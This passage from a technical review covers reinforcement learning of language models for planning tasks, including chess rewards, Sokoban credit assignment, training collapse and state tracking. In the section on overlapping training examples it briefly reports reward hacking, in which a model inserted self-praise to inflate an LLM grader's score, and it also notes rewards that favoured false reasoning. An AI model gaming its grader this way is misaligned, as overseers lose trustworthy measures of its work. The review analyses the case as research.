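When both methods use fresh attempts, the details of the loss matter, as the gap between plain DPO and Flow-GRPO shows. Preference training can also use fresh attempts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes online versions of DPO that sample new answers from the current model during training. A direct test would train DPO and GRPO on the same planning task, each with both fixed and fresh attempts and with the same number of checker calls. None of these studies did that, so the case for fresh attempts rests on comparisons in which the loss, the amount of data or the task also changed.

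## Chess: partial credit for good moves and an early plateau

A Countdown answer is either right or wrong, but strong chess programs can estimate how good each move is, so a trainer can give partial credit. The shared-run reward for plans, by contrast, measured only resemblance to a reference answer. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used a chess program's estimates as the reward for training small language models by RL. Partial credit usually worked better than a right-or-wrong reward, but every model stopped improving once it could solve about 25–30% of the test puzzles.

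### One position under two rewards

The training data came from puzzles on the chess site Lichess, each consisting of a position and the sequence of moves that wins from it. Hwang and colleagues split the solutions into 19,200 single positions, each paired with its best move. The prompt gave the position in a compact text code and listed every legal move. The model wrote out its reasoning and then chose a move.

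The sparse reward was 1 for the best move and 0 for any other. The dense reward was

$$r = Q_\theta(s,a) \in [0,1]$$

where $Q_\theta$ is a chess network's estimate of the player's chance of winning after move $a$ in position $s$. The network has 270 million parameters and learned from 15 billion moves that Stockfish, a leading chess program, had evaluated. It solves 95.4% of Lichess puzzles by itself. Both versions added 0.1 for the right format and 0.1 for writing in English.

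One of the published examples shows how the two rewards differ. White, to move, has a queen on e5, a king on g1 and three pawns. Black has a king on g8, rooks on b7 and d4, and five pawns, including one on d5 and one on e6. Suppose the model makes eight attempts that produce three different moves. The win probabilities below are illustrative, and the advantages are what GRPO would calculate from them.

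| Move | What happens | Attempts | Sparse reward | Sparse advantage | Dense reward | Dense advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qxd4 | The queen takes an undefended rook | 1 | 1 | +2.65 | 0.95 | +2.36 |
| Qe3 | The queen retreats, and the rook can escape | 4 | 0 | −0.38 | 0.30 | +0.08 |
| Qxd5 | The queen takes a pawn, and Black takes the queen | 3 | 0 | −0.38 | 0.02 | −0.90 |

The sparse reward gives a harmless retreat and the loss of a queen the same low score, but the dense reward scores the retreat higher. If no attempt finds Qxd4, the sparse reward gives no signal, while the dense reward still pushes the model from Qxd5 towards Qe3.

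In the published example, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had already trained on the dense reward chose Qxd5. Its reasoning mentioned two queens and a rook on the first rank, though the board has one queen and no rook there. It also wrongly described a queen move to c7 as a check.

### What each kind of training achieved

Hwang and colleagues trained the base versions of Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B for 150 GRPO steps. They tested the models on 10,000 new puzzles and counted a puzzle as solved only if every move matched the solution.

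| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Dense reward | Rose, then levelled off at about 25–30% |
| Sparse reward | Failed completely for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B |
| SFT on best moves, no reasoning | Below the dense reward |
| SFT on 1,000 reasoning examples, then the dense reward | Similar plateau for Qwen2.5-7B, lower for Llama-3.1-8B |

For comparison, a chess model with a rating of 1800 solves 66.5%. (Ratings measure playing strength, and a 200-point lead means an expected score of about 76%.)

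The comparison with SFT favours RL for the same reasons as in Blocksworld. The supervised examples contained no reasoning, and only the RL model got feedback on its own moves. In chess, that feedback came from a network trained on far more chess data.

The rarity of success probably wasn't the only reason the sparse reward failed. In a later experiment in *VAM*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled eight answers to each of 100,000 positions from the instruction-tuned versions of the two Qwen models. The smaller model picked the puzzle's move 5.7% of the time and the larger one 8.9%. At 5.7%, about 38% of groups of eight would contain a success, which is enough to learn something. Hwang and colleagues' published sample from the 3-billion-parameter model after sparse training is close to nonsense and never gives a readable answer. Their settings included a small bonus for randomness in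 the output, and with little reward to counter it, the bonus may have helped push the model towards noise.

The exact form of the dense reward mattered less. Hwang and colleagues also tried a reward based on a move's rank among the legal moves. Qwen2.5-7B learned faster with it at first, but both models ended at about the same level. Their printed formula gives the top-ranked move 0 and the worst move 1, presumably by mistake. Zhang and colleagues compared three versions on their own models, and the expected score, which counts a draw as half a win, gave the strongest learning curve.

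### Did the models understand the board?

Hwang and colleagues concluded that the models had too little chess knowledge for RL to build on. They tested three base models and their instruction-tuned versions on two tasks. In the first, the model received a position and one to five legal moves and had to write the resulting position. All six models scored 0.0%. In the second, the model had to choose the better of two moves. The instruction-tuned versions scored 52% to 54%, where guessing gives 50%, and the base versions scored 13% to 43%.

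In another experiment that supports this conclusion, the models learned nothing useful from RL when the prompt did not list the legal moves. The reward is a single number for each move, with no explanation, so a model that does not know how a bishop moves has to infer it from thousands of these numbers.

The diagnosis is plausible, but these tests don't establish it. A model that misplaces one piece every time would score 0.0% on writing out a whole position, the same as a model that understands nothing. The reported scores are also for the models before RL, so they don't show what RL failed to teach.

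Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) later measured this in *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*. They used SFT on 10,000 examples built from Stockfish's evaluations to teach Qwen3-8B to write its analysis in a fixed format, then trained it by RL with the same chess network as the reward. RL improved the model's moves but made its stated reasons worse. The model correctly named the piece a move captures and its square 39.9% of the time after SFT, but 21.5% after RL. The share of answers in which it chose the move it had itself rated highest also fell, from 96% to 72%.

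When Kim and colleagues added a process reward for correct statements about captures, checks and win rates, capture accuracy rose to 61.5%. RL can therefore improve what a model writes about the board if the reward covers it. But the model found the best move 53.6% of the time, barely more than the 53.4% without the process reward. This weakens the idea that poor board knowledge limited its choice of moves, although a model's written claims may not reflect everything it uses to choose.

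### Size, training length and exploration

Model size doesn't explain the plateau within the range researchers have tested. After SFT and RL, Kim and colleagues' models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters found the best move in 51.4%, 54.6% and 53.4% of positions. Size did matter without SFT, when the smallest model never produced a usable answer. Much larger models are not reliably better at whole puzzles. In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 solved 55.6% of puzzles, while Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion parameters, solved only 9.1%, slightly fewer than an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model they had trained on chess.

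Short training is a more serious possible explanation for the plateau. Hwang and colleagues ran 150 steps of 128 positions each, exactly one pass through their 19,200 examples. Kim and colleagues ran 300 steps, drew on 50,000 puzzles and used newer models. RL alone took Qwen3-8B to 50.7%, nearly twice the old plateau, but they scored single positions, while Hwang and colleagues required the whole solution. A model that finds each move 53% of the time would solve only 28% of puzzles that need two moves and 15% of those that need three. The newer models may therefore play at much the same level as the older ones.

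Zhang and colleagues point to exploration instead. A model that keeps suggesting the same few moves gives GRPO little to compare. Their method lists the allowed moves in the prompt and samples a group of eight. If none of the eight is the best move, it removes the moves already tried from the list and samples again, for up to four rounds. Qwen2.5-3B trained this way beat Qwen2.5-7B trained with ordinary GRPO on the same positions and with the same number of attempts. Both methods beat training with SFT on the models' own correct answers. Some of the apparent limit on knowledge may therefore come from the model trying too few different moves.

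The move notation makes all these scores harder to interpret. Standard chess notation marks check with a plus sign and checkmate with a hash sign, so a list of legal moves can give away the answer. In another of Hwang and colleagues' examples, the list includes "Qg7#", and the model chose it after describing it as direct but risky. Kim and colleagues also saw models rely on the hash sign. When Hwang and colleagues used plain coordinates such as "g6g7", which lack these marks, performance dropped substantially. They suggest this is because coordinates are rarer in pretraining data, but losing the hints could also explain some of the drop. Zhang and colleagues chose coordinates to avoid those hints.

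### More supervised training before RL

If the models lacked chess knowledge, 1,000 reasoning examples may have been too few. *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (Tang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used about 39,000. For each puzzle, Stockfish supplied the winning line, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote an explanation as if it were discovering the solution. Qwen3-4B had solved almost nothing before SFT on these explanations. Afterward, it found the first move of 19.3% of the test puzzles when trained on 8,000 examples, 29.7% with 16,000, and 40.9% with the full set. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the full set reached only 42.2%, so the amount of data mattered much more than the size of the model.

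RL with a right-or-wrong reward then raised the 4-billion-parameter model to 48.1%. This sparse reward worked because the model already succeeded often. Tang and colleagues also tried partial credit for a move that had the right starting square or the right destination. A credit of 0.5 lowered the score to 39.3%, and 0.2 gave 41.6%. Sharing a square with the best move is weak evidence that a move is good, since a queen can leave the right square and still be captured on the next move.

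RL raised scores by 14 points on beginner puzzles and by 9 on intermediate and advanced ones, but the score on expert puzzles fell from 26% to 22%. Each level had only 100 puzzles, so that drop could be due to chance.

In *ChessArena*, Liu and colleagues tested models on whole games as well as puzzles. They trained Qwen3-8B with SFT, first on general chess discussions and then on about 21,000 answers from stronger models, filtered with Stockfish. After that, they used GRPO on 56,000 positions, rewarding the model for following the format, making a legal move and choosing one of Stockfish's top three moves.

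| Measure | Before training | After SFT | After SFT and RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 1335 | 1612 | 1776 |
| Chose a top-three move from the legal list | 13.4% | 23.4% | 40.2% |
| Named the piece on a given square | 36.0% | 70.5% | 79.0% |
| Share of the moves it listed for a piece that were legal | 14.1% | 51.9% | 52.6% |

A player that picked legal moves at random had a rating of 1524, so the untrained model was worse than random. SFT supplied most of the knowledge of pieces and rules, and RL mainly improved the choice of moves. This pattern supports Hwang and colleagues' diagnosis better than their own tests do. The ratings are rough, because the final model played only 16 games and its 95% interval, 1593 to 1959, overlaps the SFT model's.

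RL did raise the share of legal moves, from 66.3% after SFT to 87.6%, when the prompt left out the list of legal moves. But larger RL datasets brought no further improvement, and the final model solved only 10.5% of whole puzzles, compared with 74.6% for Maia-1100, a chess network that imitates amateur players. The reward may partly explain the low score, because it gave the third-best move as much credit as the best, while a puzzle usually has only one solution.

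Of the 2026 studies, the one by Tang and colleagues makes the best case that more supervised data can move the plateau, though they tested only first moves. Their model's skill did not carry over to full games. It lost all 32 it played in a later test, reported in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026).

### Connecting a language model to a chess network

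Bhaskar and colleagues got well past the plateau without a policy gradient. Their system, QUEEN, joins a 3-billion-parameter language model to a 240-million-parameter chess network. New connecting layers give the language model access to the chess network's internal representation of the board. Training began with questions that a program could generate and check, such as which piece is on a square or which moves are legal. Later questions covered the same things for the position after up to eight more moves.

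QUEEN then underwent SFT on explanations by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, followed by seven rounds of training on improved versions of its own answers. In each round, it proposed three promising moves and explained the positions they led to. Another language model merged these into one explanation, Stockfish removed merged explanations whose moves were worse than the original answer's, and QUEEN trained on the rest with the supervised loss.

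QUEEN's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over the seven rounds. In the same test, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 2071 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 2201. The median grandmaster on Lichess has a rating of 2730. On 1,000 tactical puzzles, QUEEN wrote a line of moves without a serious mistake 68.8% of the time, compared with 66.9% for Gemini.

Two ablations, both measured before the seven rounds, show that the board knowledge mattered a lot. Replacing the chess network with a written list of pieces cut the share of puzzles with an acceptable first move from 73.9% to 9.7%. Keeping the network but skipping the board questions cut it to 1.3%. In both cases the rating fell to 514, the same rating as the model that lost every game.

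QUEEN has two advantages that the earlier models lacked. It receives an expert network's representation of the position, even at test time, and Stockfish filters its training data. Its success is therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary language model could learn from the same number of examples. The results do show that supervised training on a model's own attempts can greatly improve playing strength if the model can read the board and a strong evaluator filters the attempts. Bhaskar and colleagues did not run GRPO from the same starting point, so it is unclear whether RL would have done as well once the model could read the board.

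## Sokoban and other games played over many turns

Hwang and colleagues trained their chess models on single positions, so a bad move affected only its own score. In a game played over many turns, each position depends on the model's earlier moves. Planning is easier in one respect, because the model sees the current state after each turn and can revise a plan that isn't working. But learning is harder, because the reward for an episode (one complete attempt at the game) covers many decisions, and the training method has to estimate how much each one contributed. RL researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

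### A box in a corner

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto marked targets by walking into them. The player can't pull boxes, so a box against a wall can only slide along it, because the player would have to stand inside the wall to push it away, and a box in a corner can't move at all.

In the grids below, # is a wall, P the player, X the box and O the target.

```
Solvable       After one push to the right

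######         ######
#____#         #____#
#OPX_#         #O_PX#
######         ######
```

The first position takes six moves to solve: up, right, right, down, left, left. The player walks around the box and pushes it left twice. If the player pushes right first, the box lands in the corner and the puzzle can no longer be solved.

Once a model makes a Sokoban puzzle unsolvable, it learns almost nothing from the rest of the episode, because clever and aimless moves both end in failure and earn nearly the same reward. GRPO treats every move of a failed attempt alike, so it also discourages later moves that would be right in another position. If a model has a 15% chance of making the puzzle unsolvable on each turn, it does so in 56% of its five-turn episodes and plays about a quarter of its turns in unsolvable positions.

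### Early gains, then collapse

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained small language models by RL in four environments:

- **Bandit** is a single choice between two named options. One always pays 0.15, and the other pays 1 a quarter of the time.
- **Sokoban** uses a 6×6 grid with one box. Solving the puzzle earns 10 points, a box on or off its target changes the score by 1, and every action costs 0.1.
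- **Frozen Lake** is a grid of slippery ice with holes in it. A move goes in the intended direction a third of the time and sideways otherwise, and only reaching the goal earns a reward.
- **WebShop** is a simulated online shop in which the model has to find and buy a product that fits a request.

The model was Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, except in WebShop, where it was the 3-billion-parameter version. In each round of training, the model played 16 episodes from each of eight starting positions. On every turn it wrote some reasoning and then one or more actions, and the environment returned the new state. An episode lasted up to five turns and ten actions. PPO or GRPO then updated the model using the rewards from whole episodes. Most runs lasted up to 200 rounds.

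Both methods improved quickly on Bandit and Sokoban and then collapsed. PPO held out longer than GRPO and reached a higher score. On Frozen Lake, GRPO was the more stable of the two, and on WebShop both worked. Wang and colleagues tracked the spread of rewards among attempts at the same problem, and also the gradient norm, which measures how large an update the training data call for:

| Environment | Spread of rewards (PPO) | Average reward (PPO) | Spike in gradient norm |
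|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Lowest around step 70 | Peaks at step 120 | Step 170 |
| Sokoban | Collapses near step 10 | Collapses near step 10 | Step 110 |
| Frozen Lake | Drops sharply at step 40 | Collapses at step 90 | Step 90 |

They recommend the spread of rewards as an early warning and treat a gradient spike as the point after which recovery is unlikely. But a shrinking spread is ambiguous, because it also occurs when a model succeeds almost every time. On Frozen Lake the spread dropped while performance was near its best, and in the Sokoban run it gave no warning.

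### The echo trap

The collapse also appeared in the text. Before training, the Bandit model gave varied reasons for preferring an option named Dragon or one named Phoenix. By step 150, its answers were all close variations on "My initial intention is to pick arm Dragon", without giving reasons. Wang and colleagues call this the echo trap. The model trains on its own successful outputs, so their phrasing becomes more common with each round. This resembles the narrowing to a single path in the graph experiments. Dragon was the better option, with an average payout of 0.25, so the stock answer was correct for this task, but such answers do harm when the situation changes.

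In Sokoban, the model's reasoning shrank from an average of 307 tokens to 90 over 200 training steps. A version trained to act without reasoning solved 20.7% of the puzzles, against 21.5% for the version with reasoning. When the grid used unfamiliar symbols, the version without reasoning solved 26.2%, against 18.8%. In one published episode, the model solved the puzzle even though its reasoning mistakenly described pushing the target. The reward depended only on the state of the board and a penalty for moves, so training did not favour accurate reasoning over short or false reasoning.

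PPO's longer survival probably comes from its critic, whose estimates give a smoother signal than a comparison of whole episodes. The critic is less useful on Frozen Lake, where almost identical positions can end very differently by chance, which makes their values hard to learn.

### Remedies, and a supervised model that did better

Wang and colleagues' main remedy was to rank the starting positions in each round by how much the rewards varied among the 16 attempts, and to train only on the most varied. With PPO on Frozen Lake, keeping the top 75% of positions extended stable training from 100 steps to 140, and keeping the top 50% prevented the collapse. GRPO benefited only modestly. Dropping the KL penalty and letting the probability of good tokens rise by up to 28% per update instead of 20% also raised scores and delayed the collapse.

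Reusing one batch of episodes for five or ten updates slowed learning. A model that could take only one action per turn solved 12.1% of the Sokoban puzzles, compared with 33.6% for up to six actions and 22.3% for up to seven. Some of the gain from one to six actions must come from the turn limit, because a model that takes one action in each of five turns cannot solve a puzzle that needs six moves.

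Direct training beat all of these results on Sokoban. In an appendix, Wang and colleagues found 1,000 solutions by exhaustive search and used them to train a model with SFT to output the next action at each turn. It reached 74.6%, compared with 20.3% for the stabilised RL method. On Frozen Lake the two were close, at 23.0% and 21.8%. The supervised model had the advantage that a solver had already supplied a good action for every position in its examples. That advantage is realistic where a solver exists, though, and the gap on Sokoban is far larger than any gain from stabilising RL.

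### Credit for each turn

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Turn-PPO*, built on the RAGEN code and found that GRPO crashed on Sokoban with both 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. They looked for the cause on WebShop, where Qwen3-1.7B crashed most often when it wrote long reasoning, and tried three changes to GRPO:

- **No division by the spread of rewards.** As with Belcamino and colleagues' reward scale, dividing by a small spread magnifies trivial differences. Removing the division did not prevent the crash.
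- **No KL penalty.** This had almost no effect.
- **More questions per batch, with fewer attempts at each.** This delayed the crash slightly.

Li and colleagues concluded that the problem is how GRPO assigns credit. It gives every turn the same advantage, although some turns are much harder or more important than others, and it estimates that advantage from a few noisy episodes.

Their method keeps PPO's critic but applies it once per turn instead of once per token. If $V_n$ is the expected reward before turn $n$, the credit for that turn is, in the simplest version,

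$$A_n = V_{n+1} - V_n$$

and for the last turn it is the actual reward minus $V_n$. The table works through an invented five-turn episode in which solving the puzzle earns 1. The GRPO column assumes that one of four attempts succeeded and this was one of the failures.

| Turn | What the model does | Expected reward before the turn | Turn-level credit | GRPO credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walks around to the useful side of the box | 0.40 | +0.15 | −0.58 |
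| 2 | Pushes the box into a corner | 0.55 | −0.50 | −0.58 |
| 3 | Walks left | 0.05 | −0.03 | −0.58 |
| 4 | Tries to push the box again | 0.02 | 0.00 | −0.58 |
| 5 | Walks right | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.58 |

With a good critic, almost all the blame falls on turn 2, and the wasted turns after it hardly affect the model. Treating each turn as a step, rather than each token, also makes it practical to discount later rewards. A discount of 1% per step leaves 95% of a reward after five turns, but almost nothing after a thousand tokens.

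| Environment and model | GRPO | PPO by token | PPO by turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Crash | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Crash | 2.90 | 3.74 |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B, no reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B, long reasoning | Crash | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The figures are average rewards. Ordinary PPO already prevented every crash, so the stability comes from the critic. Switching to PPO by turn adds a further gain that is clear only on Sokoban. Some of that gain may come from more cautious updates rather than from how credit is assigned. PPO by turn limits the change in probability of a whole turn at once, and if each of 100 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the turn becomes 2.7 times as likely. The limit therefore applies much more often than it does for single tokens.

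A Sokoban solver can calculate which positions are hopeless, whereas a critic has to learn this. *CAST* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the number of moves still needed to score each move by how much closer it brings the puzzle to a solution. In the example grid, stepping up scores +1 because the distance falls from six to five, while pushing the box into the corner scores −6 because the whole remaining solution is lost. RAGEN's reward is −0.1 for either move. CAST then shrinks extreme scores (−6 becomes about −2.5, and +1 becomes 0.88) so that a few very bad moves don't dominate the update, and adds the result to GRPO's usual advantage.

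With Qwen3-4B, this method beat RL methods that use only the final result on Sokoban, Minesweeper and the sliding-block game Rush Hour, including on harder levels than those in training. The paper describes only RL methods as trained baselines, so the comparison doesn't show whether SFT on the solver's moves would have done as well. Most tasks also have no solver. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, lists alternatives such as having a second language model judge each turn.

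### Did the models run out of variety?

Li and colleagues doubt that a loss of variety caused their crashes, which is hard to reconcile with the echo trap. Their main evidence is a plot showing that the spread of rewards does not collapse. The plot measures variety in results, not in the text, so the model's reasoning could still have become repetitive.

The usual measure of variety in the text is entropy, which is high when the model's next token is hard to predict. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), largely the same group that ran the first RAGEN study, found in *RAGEN-2* that entropy can miss the problem. A model may phrase its reasoning in many ways that all have little to do with the puzzle, which they call template collapse. To detect it, they calculate how likely the model would have been to write a piece of reasoning for each prompt in the batch. If the reasoning fits its own puzzle,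 that prompt should usually score highest. With 64 prompts and fully generic reasoning, it would do so only 1.6% of the time. A related measure had a correlation of +0.39 with final performance, while entropy had a weak negative correlation, between −0.11 and −0.14.

Their explanation is that when the rewards for a prompt barely vary, the KL penalty and entropy bonus dominate the update and push it in the same direction whatever the puzzle. Gradient measurements agreed with this, and filtering out those prompts improved performance.

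The studies disagree most directly about the KL penalty. On this account, removing it should help, and the first RAGEN study found that it did, but Li and colleagues saw almost no effect. Their test used much longer reasoning on a different task, so both results could be right. They did not report a test of RAGEN's filter, the remedy with the best evidence.

### Searching for better episodes

*TSR* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) improves the training episodes without changing the reward or the training method. During training, the model keeps two unfinished episodes going, tries four continuations in total at each turn, and keeps the best two. If one episode pushes the box against a wall too early, the other may still succeed. PPO then trains the model on the resulting episodes. After training, the model plays without search.

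They compared this with RAGEN's filter on ordinary episodes, using Qwen2.5-3B:

| How the training episodes were made | Sokoban | Frozen Lake | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary episodes | 43.7% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Four times as many ordinary episodes | 45.2% | 49.8% | 72.8% |
| Best 16 of 32 complete episodes | 47.7% | 51.0% | 73.3% |
| Search at every turn, twice the ordinary cost | 52.3% | 60.7% | 85.3% |

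Extra computing alone therefore explains little of the gain, but extra information explains more of it on the last two games. Those games give no reward until the end, and the search ranked unfinished episodes by hints such as the distance to the goal. On Frozen Lake, using the same hints only to choose among complete episodes reached 55.6%, so about 7 of the 12 points came from the hints and 5 from searching turn by turn.

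Too much search lowered the success rate on Frozen Lake. It fell to 53.8% with 20 unfinished episodes in play and to 45.1% with 30, below the result without search. The surviving episodes had become so unlike the model's normal play that it couldn't learn from them effectively.

The improvement is real, but it doesn't show that the search prevents collapse, because no method in the Sokoban comparison, including the baseline, had a gradient spike. 52.3% is still well below the 74.6% that RAGEN reported for SFT on solver moves, a method that Djuhera and colleagues leave out of their main comparison.

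### Training examples that share a history

Another kind of collapse came from overlapping training examples. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by Alibaba's Qwen team, describes models that predict what an environment will return after an action but do not choose the actions themselves. The team first turned each recorded session into several RL examples, one for every turn to be predicted, so the example for turn 10 contained the whole history of the example for turn 9 plus one more turn. RL on these examples quickly collapsed. Using a single random turn from each session solved the problem.

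The team relates this to the echo trap. The comparison is plausible, because a batch of near-duplicates trains the model on much the same thing many times. But the models predicted only one reply at a time, so the problem cannot have come from dividing credit among turns. The report also gives no measurements of how overlap leads to collapse.

A language model graded most of the predictions, and the model in training also learned to raise its reward by inserting phrases praising its own output. As part of its solution, the team based a tenth of the reward on checks by a program, which self-praise can't influence.

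### Training on one turn at a time

*Training Task Reasoning LLM Agents for Multi-turn Task Planning* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories, avoids the credit problem by never training on whole episodes. In its cooking simulation, the model has to prepare a burger in at most 10 steps, a cheeseburger in 15 or a double cheeseburger in 23. Llama-3.3-70B served as the expert and supplied about 100 successful sessions per task. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B on these sessions, then trained it by GRPO on individual situations. An action earned 0.9 for matching the expert's and 0.1 for having the right format.

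They also prove a lower bound. Let $P_t$ be the chance of finishing the task in the fewest possible steps from turn $t$, and $T$ the length of the expert's solution. Then

$$P_t^{\text{GRPO}} \;\ge\; P_t^{\text{SFT}} - 4\delta\,(T-t)$$

where $\delta$ limits how differently a model can behave in a new situation and in the most similar training situation. The proof uses the fact that a shortest solution requires the right action at every turn. GRPO doesn't lower the chance of the right action in the training situations, and moving to new ones costs at most $4\delta$ per turn.

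The bound is weak for long tasks. With $\delta = 0.01$ and 23 steps left, it allows the success rate to fall by 92 points. It never guarantees an improvement, and it assumes that each task has only one shortest solution, which is often false in Sokoban and Blocksworld. The case for the method has to rest on the experiments:

| Task | Llama-3.3-70B (expert) | 1.5B after SFT | 1.5B after SFT and GRPO |
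|---|---|---|---|
| Burger, up to 10 steps | 53% | 30% | 73% |
| Cheeseburger, up to 15 steps | 73% | 57% | 70% |
| Double cheeseburger, up to 23 steps | 20% | 13% | 30% |

The 70% success rate that Hu and colleagues report for long tasks is therefore the 15-step result, and at 23 steps the model succeeds less than a third of the time. Each figure covers ten kitchen layouts in three trials. Skill didn't transfer to a harder recipe either, as a model trained only on burgers never completed a cheeseburger.

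Even so, this is one of the fairer comparisons between SFT and RL. The GRPO stage learned from the expert's actions, which the supervised examples already contained, so RL had no extra information. The comparison lacks a control model that spent the second stage on more SFT.

### Reward, credit and data

On the cooking study's burger task, GRPO reached 73% and PPO 60%, the lowest of four methods, whereas on Sokoban GRPO crashed and PPO did not. The test was small, but the reversal makes sense because when each turn has its own reward, there is no credit to divide among turns, and a critic can only add errors. GRPO's crashes on Sokoban are therefore most likely failures of credit estimation. PPO's early collapse on Frozen Lake is probably one too, with the critic producing the bad estimates.

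The shrinking and inaccurate reasoning comes from the reward, which was the same for true and false notes. The self-praise in Qwen-AgentWorld also comes from the reward. A better method of assigning credit would not have solved either problem, since it would only have distributed the wrong reward more precisely. The collapse from overlapping histories is a data problem, since the team fixed it by changing only the choice of examples. Stale episodes and unsolvable positions are also data problems, though they slow learning more than they destabilise it.

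The echo trap is harder to explain, because rewards can have a low spread for several reasons. Every attempt may succeed, every attempt may be stuck after an early mistake, or the reward may fail to separate better attempts from worse ones. RAGEN's filter removes all three cases without distinguishing them. This may be why it helps so widely, and why its success doesn't show what causes the trap.

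SFT on a solver's moves avoids the credit problem, since every example already contains the right action for its position. But as with other forms of imitation, the examples give little guidance once the model has left the expert's path, a weakness *CAST* also points out for solvers. The strongest case for RL in these games is that the model can learn to recover from its own mistakes when they are still repairable.

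## Keeping track of a changing state

A model that writes a whole plan at once sees only the starting position, unlike a Sokoban player, who sees the board again after every turn. The model therefore has to track the state, working out what each action changes before it can choose the next. Weak state tracking is one likely reason long plans fail, since the Melbourne team's model still had trouble finishing a plan after receiving the first 15 correct actions.

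### One rule applied many times

State tracking is the repeated use of an update rule. If $s_0$ is the starting state and $a_1, a_2, \dots$ are the actions, then

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$

The function $f$ gives the state that an action leads to. In Blocksworld, the four action definitions determine $f$. To find the state after ten actions, a model has to apply $f$ ten times, each time to the result of the previous step.

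A simple case comes from Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*. Three people hold different things and trade them in pairs. Suppose Ann holds an apple, Ben a banana and Cara nothing, and the question is what Ben holds after three swaps. The prompt contains only the starting row and the list of swaps, and the model has to fill in the rest:

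| Step | Action | Ann | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | Apple | Banana | Nothing |
| 1 | Ann and Ben swap | Banana | Apple | Nothing |
| 2 | Ben and Cara swap | Banana | Nothing | Apple |
| 3 | Ann and Cara swap | Apple | Nothing | Banana |

Ben ends with nothing. A model that overlooked the first swap would mix up the apple and the banana but still answer correctly about Ben, so a right answer doesn't prove that the model tracked the whole state. Rezaee and colleagues, who did not train any models, used a similar task about people changing places in a line. They found that GPT-4o stayed at 96% or better for one to ten swaps, while the older GPT-3.5 was close to chance after a single swap.

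Small error rates compound when a model tracks a changing state, as they do over the actions of a plan. If one mistake makes every later step wrong, a model with 99% accuracy per step gets $0.99^{32} \approx 72\%$ of 32-step sequences right and $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$ of 100-step sequences. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it gets about 90% of 100-step sequences right.

Real errors only roughly follow this formula. Some disappear, for example when a model loses track of a block that a later action puts in a known place. The error rate can also rise at later steps if the states become larger or less familiar.

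In *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) prove a general error bound for supervised models that write out their steps. The error on the whole chain is at most the sum of the errors on the single steps, multiplied by a factor that depends on how many tokens each step takes but not on how many steps there are. They also construct a task in which every mistake reaches the final answer, so the sum is unavoidable in general. Because the same network carries out every step, training examples of one step help with the others. With a fixed number of examples per step, the part of the error bound that comes from limited data grows with the square root of the chain's length, so it doubles when the chain is four times as long. The theory does not cover RL fine-tuning.

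The size of the error at each step depends heavily on whether the current state is written down. If the environment displays it or the model notes it in its reasoning, the next step needs only one use of the rule. Otherwise the network has to hold the state internally and reconstruct it from the list of actions. In the graph experiments of Wang and colleagues, the latest token was always the current state, so their theory covers only the case where the state is written down.

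### Holding the state internally

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can carry out one after another before it writes the next token. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) examines how this limit affects different kinds of update. Its test, StateBench, gives a model some variables and a series of changes to them, at four levels of difficulty. The planning examples in the last column are illustrations of the same four kinds of change:

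| Kind of change | In a program | What the final value depends on | Planning example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set once | let x = 4 | The first assignment | The walls of a Sokoban grid |
| Overwrite | x = 4, later x = 2 | The last assignment to x | Stacking a block on another |
| Change by an amount | x = x + 5 | Every change to x | Flipping a lock between open and closed |
| Swap | Exchange x and y | Every variable that x has traded with, directly or indirectly | Sliding a tile in a sliding puzzle |

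Overwrites are easy to track because the model can ignore the variable's earlier values. This makes Blocksworld easier to track than it looks, since a block's position depends only on the last action that moved it. Swaps are the hardest to track because a value can pass through several variables before reaching its final one.

The StateBench team trained networks of 275 million parameters from scratch on sequences of 8 to 256 changes, then tested them on up to 64,000. Transformers learned the first two levels at the training lengths but failed on much longer sequences, with the better of two versions staying accurate up to roughly ten times the training length. On swaps, transformers did not fully learn even the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design that updates a stored memory at every token, generalised perfectly on the first three levels and partly on swaps. Hybrids of the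 two designs performed much like the recurrent one.

Performance depends on training as well as architecture. A general-purpose hybrid model with 7 billion parameters reached only about 90% accuracy on overwrites and did no better than chance on swaps, even though small hybrids trained specifically on the task had learned both. The same sequences were also harder for the models when phrased as edits to a spreadsheet.

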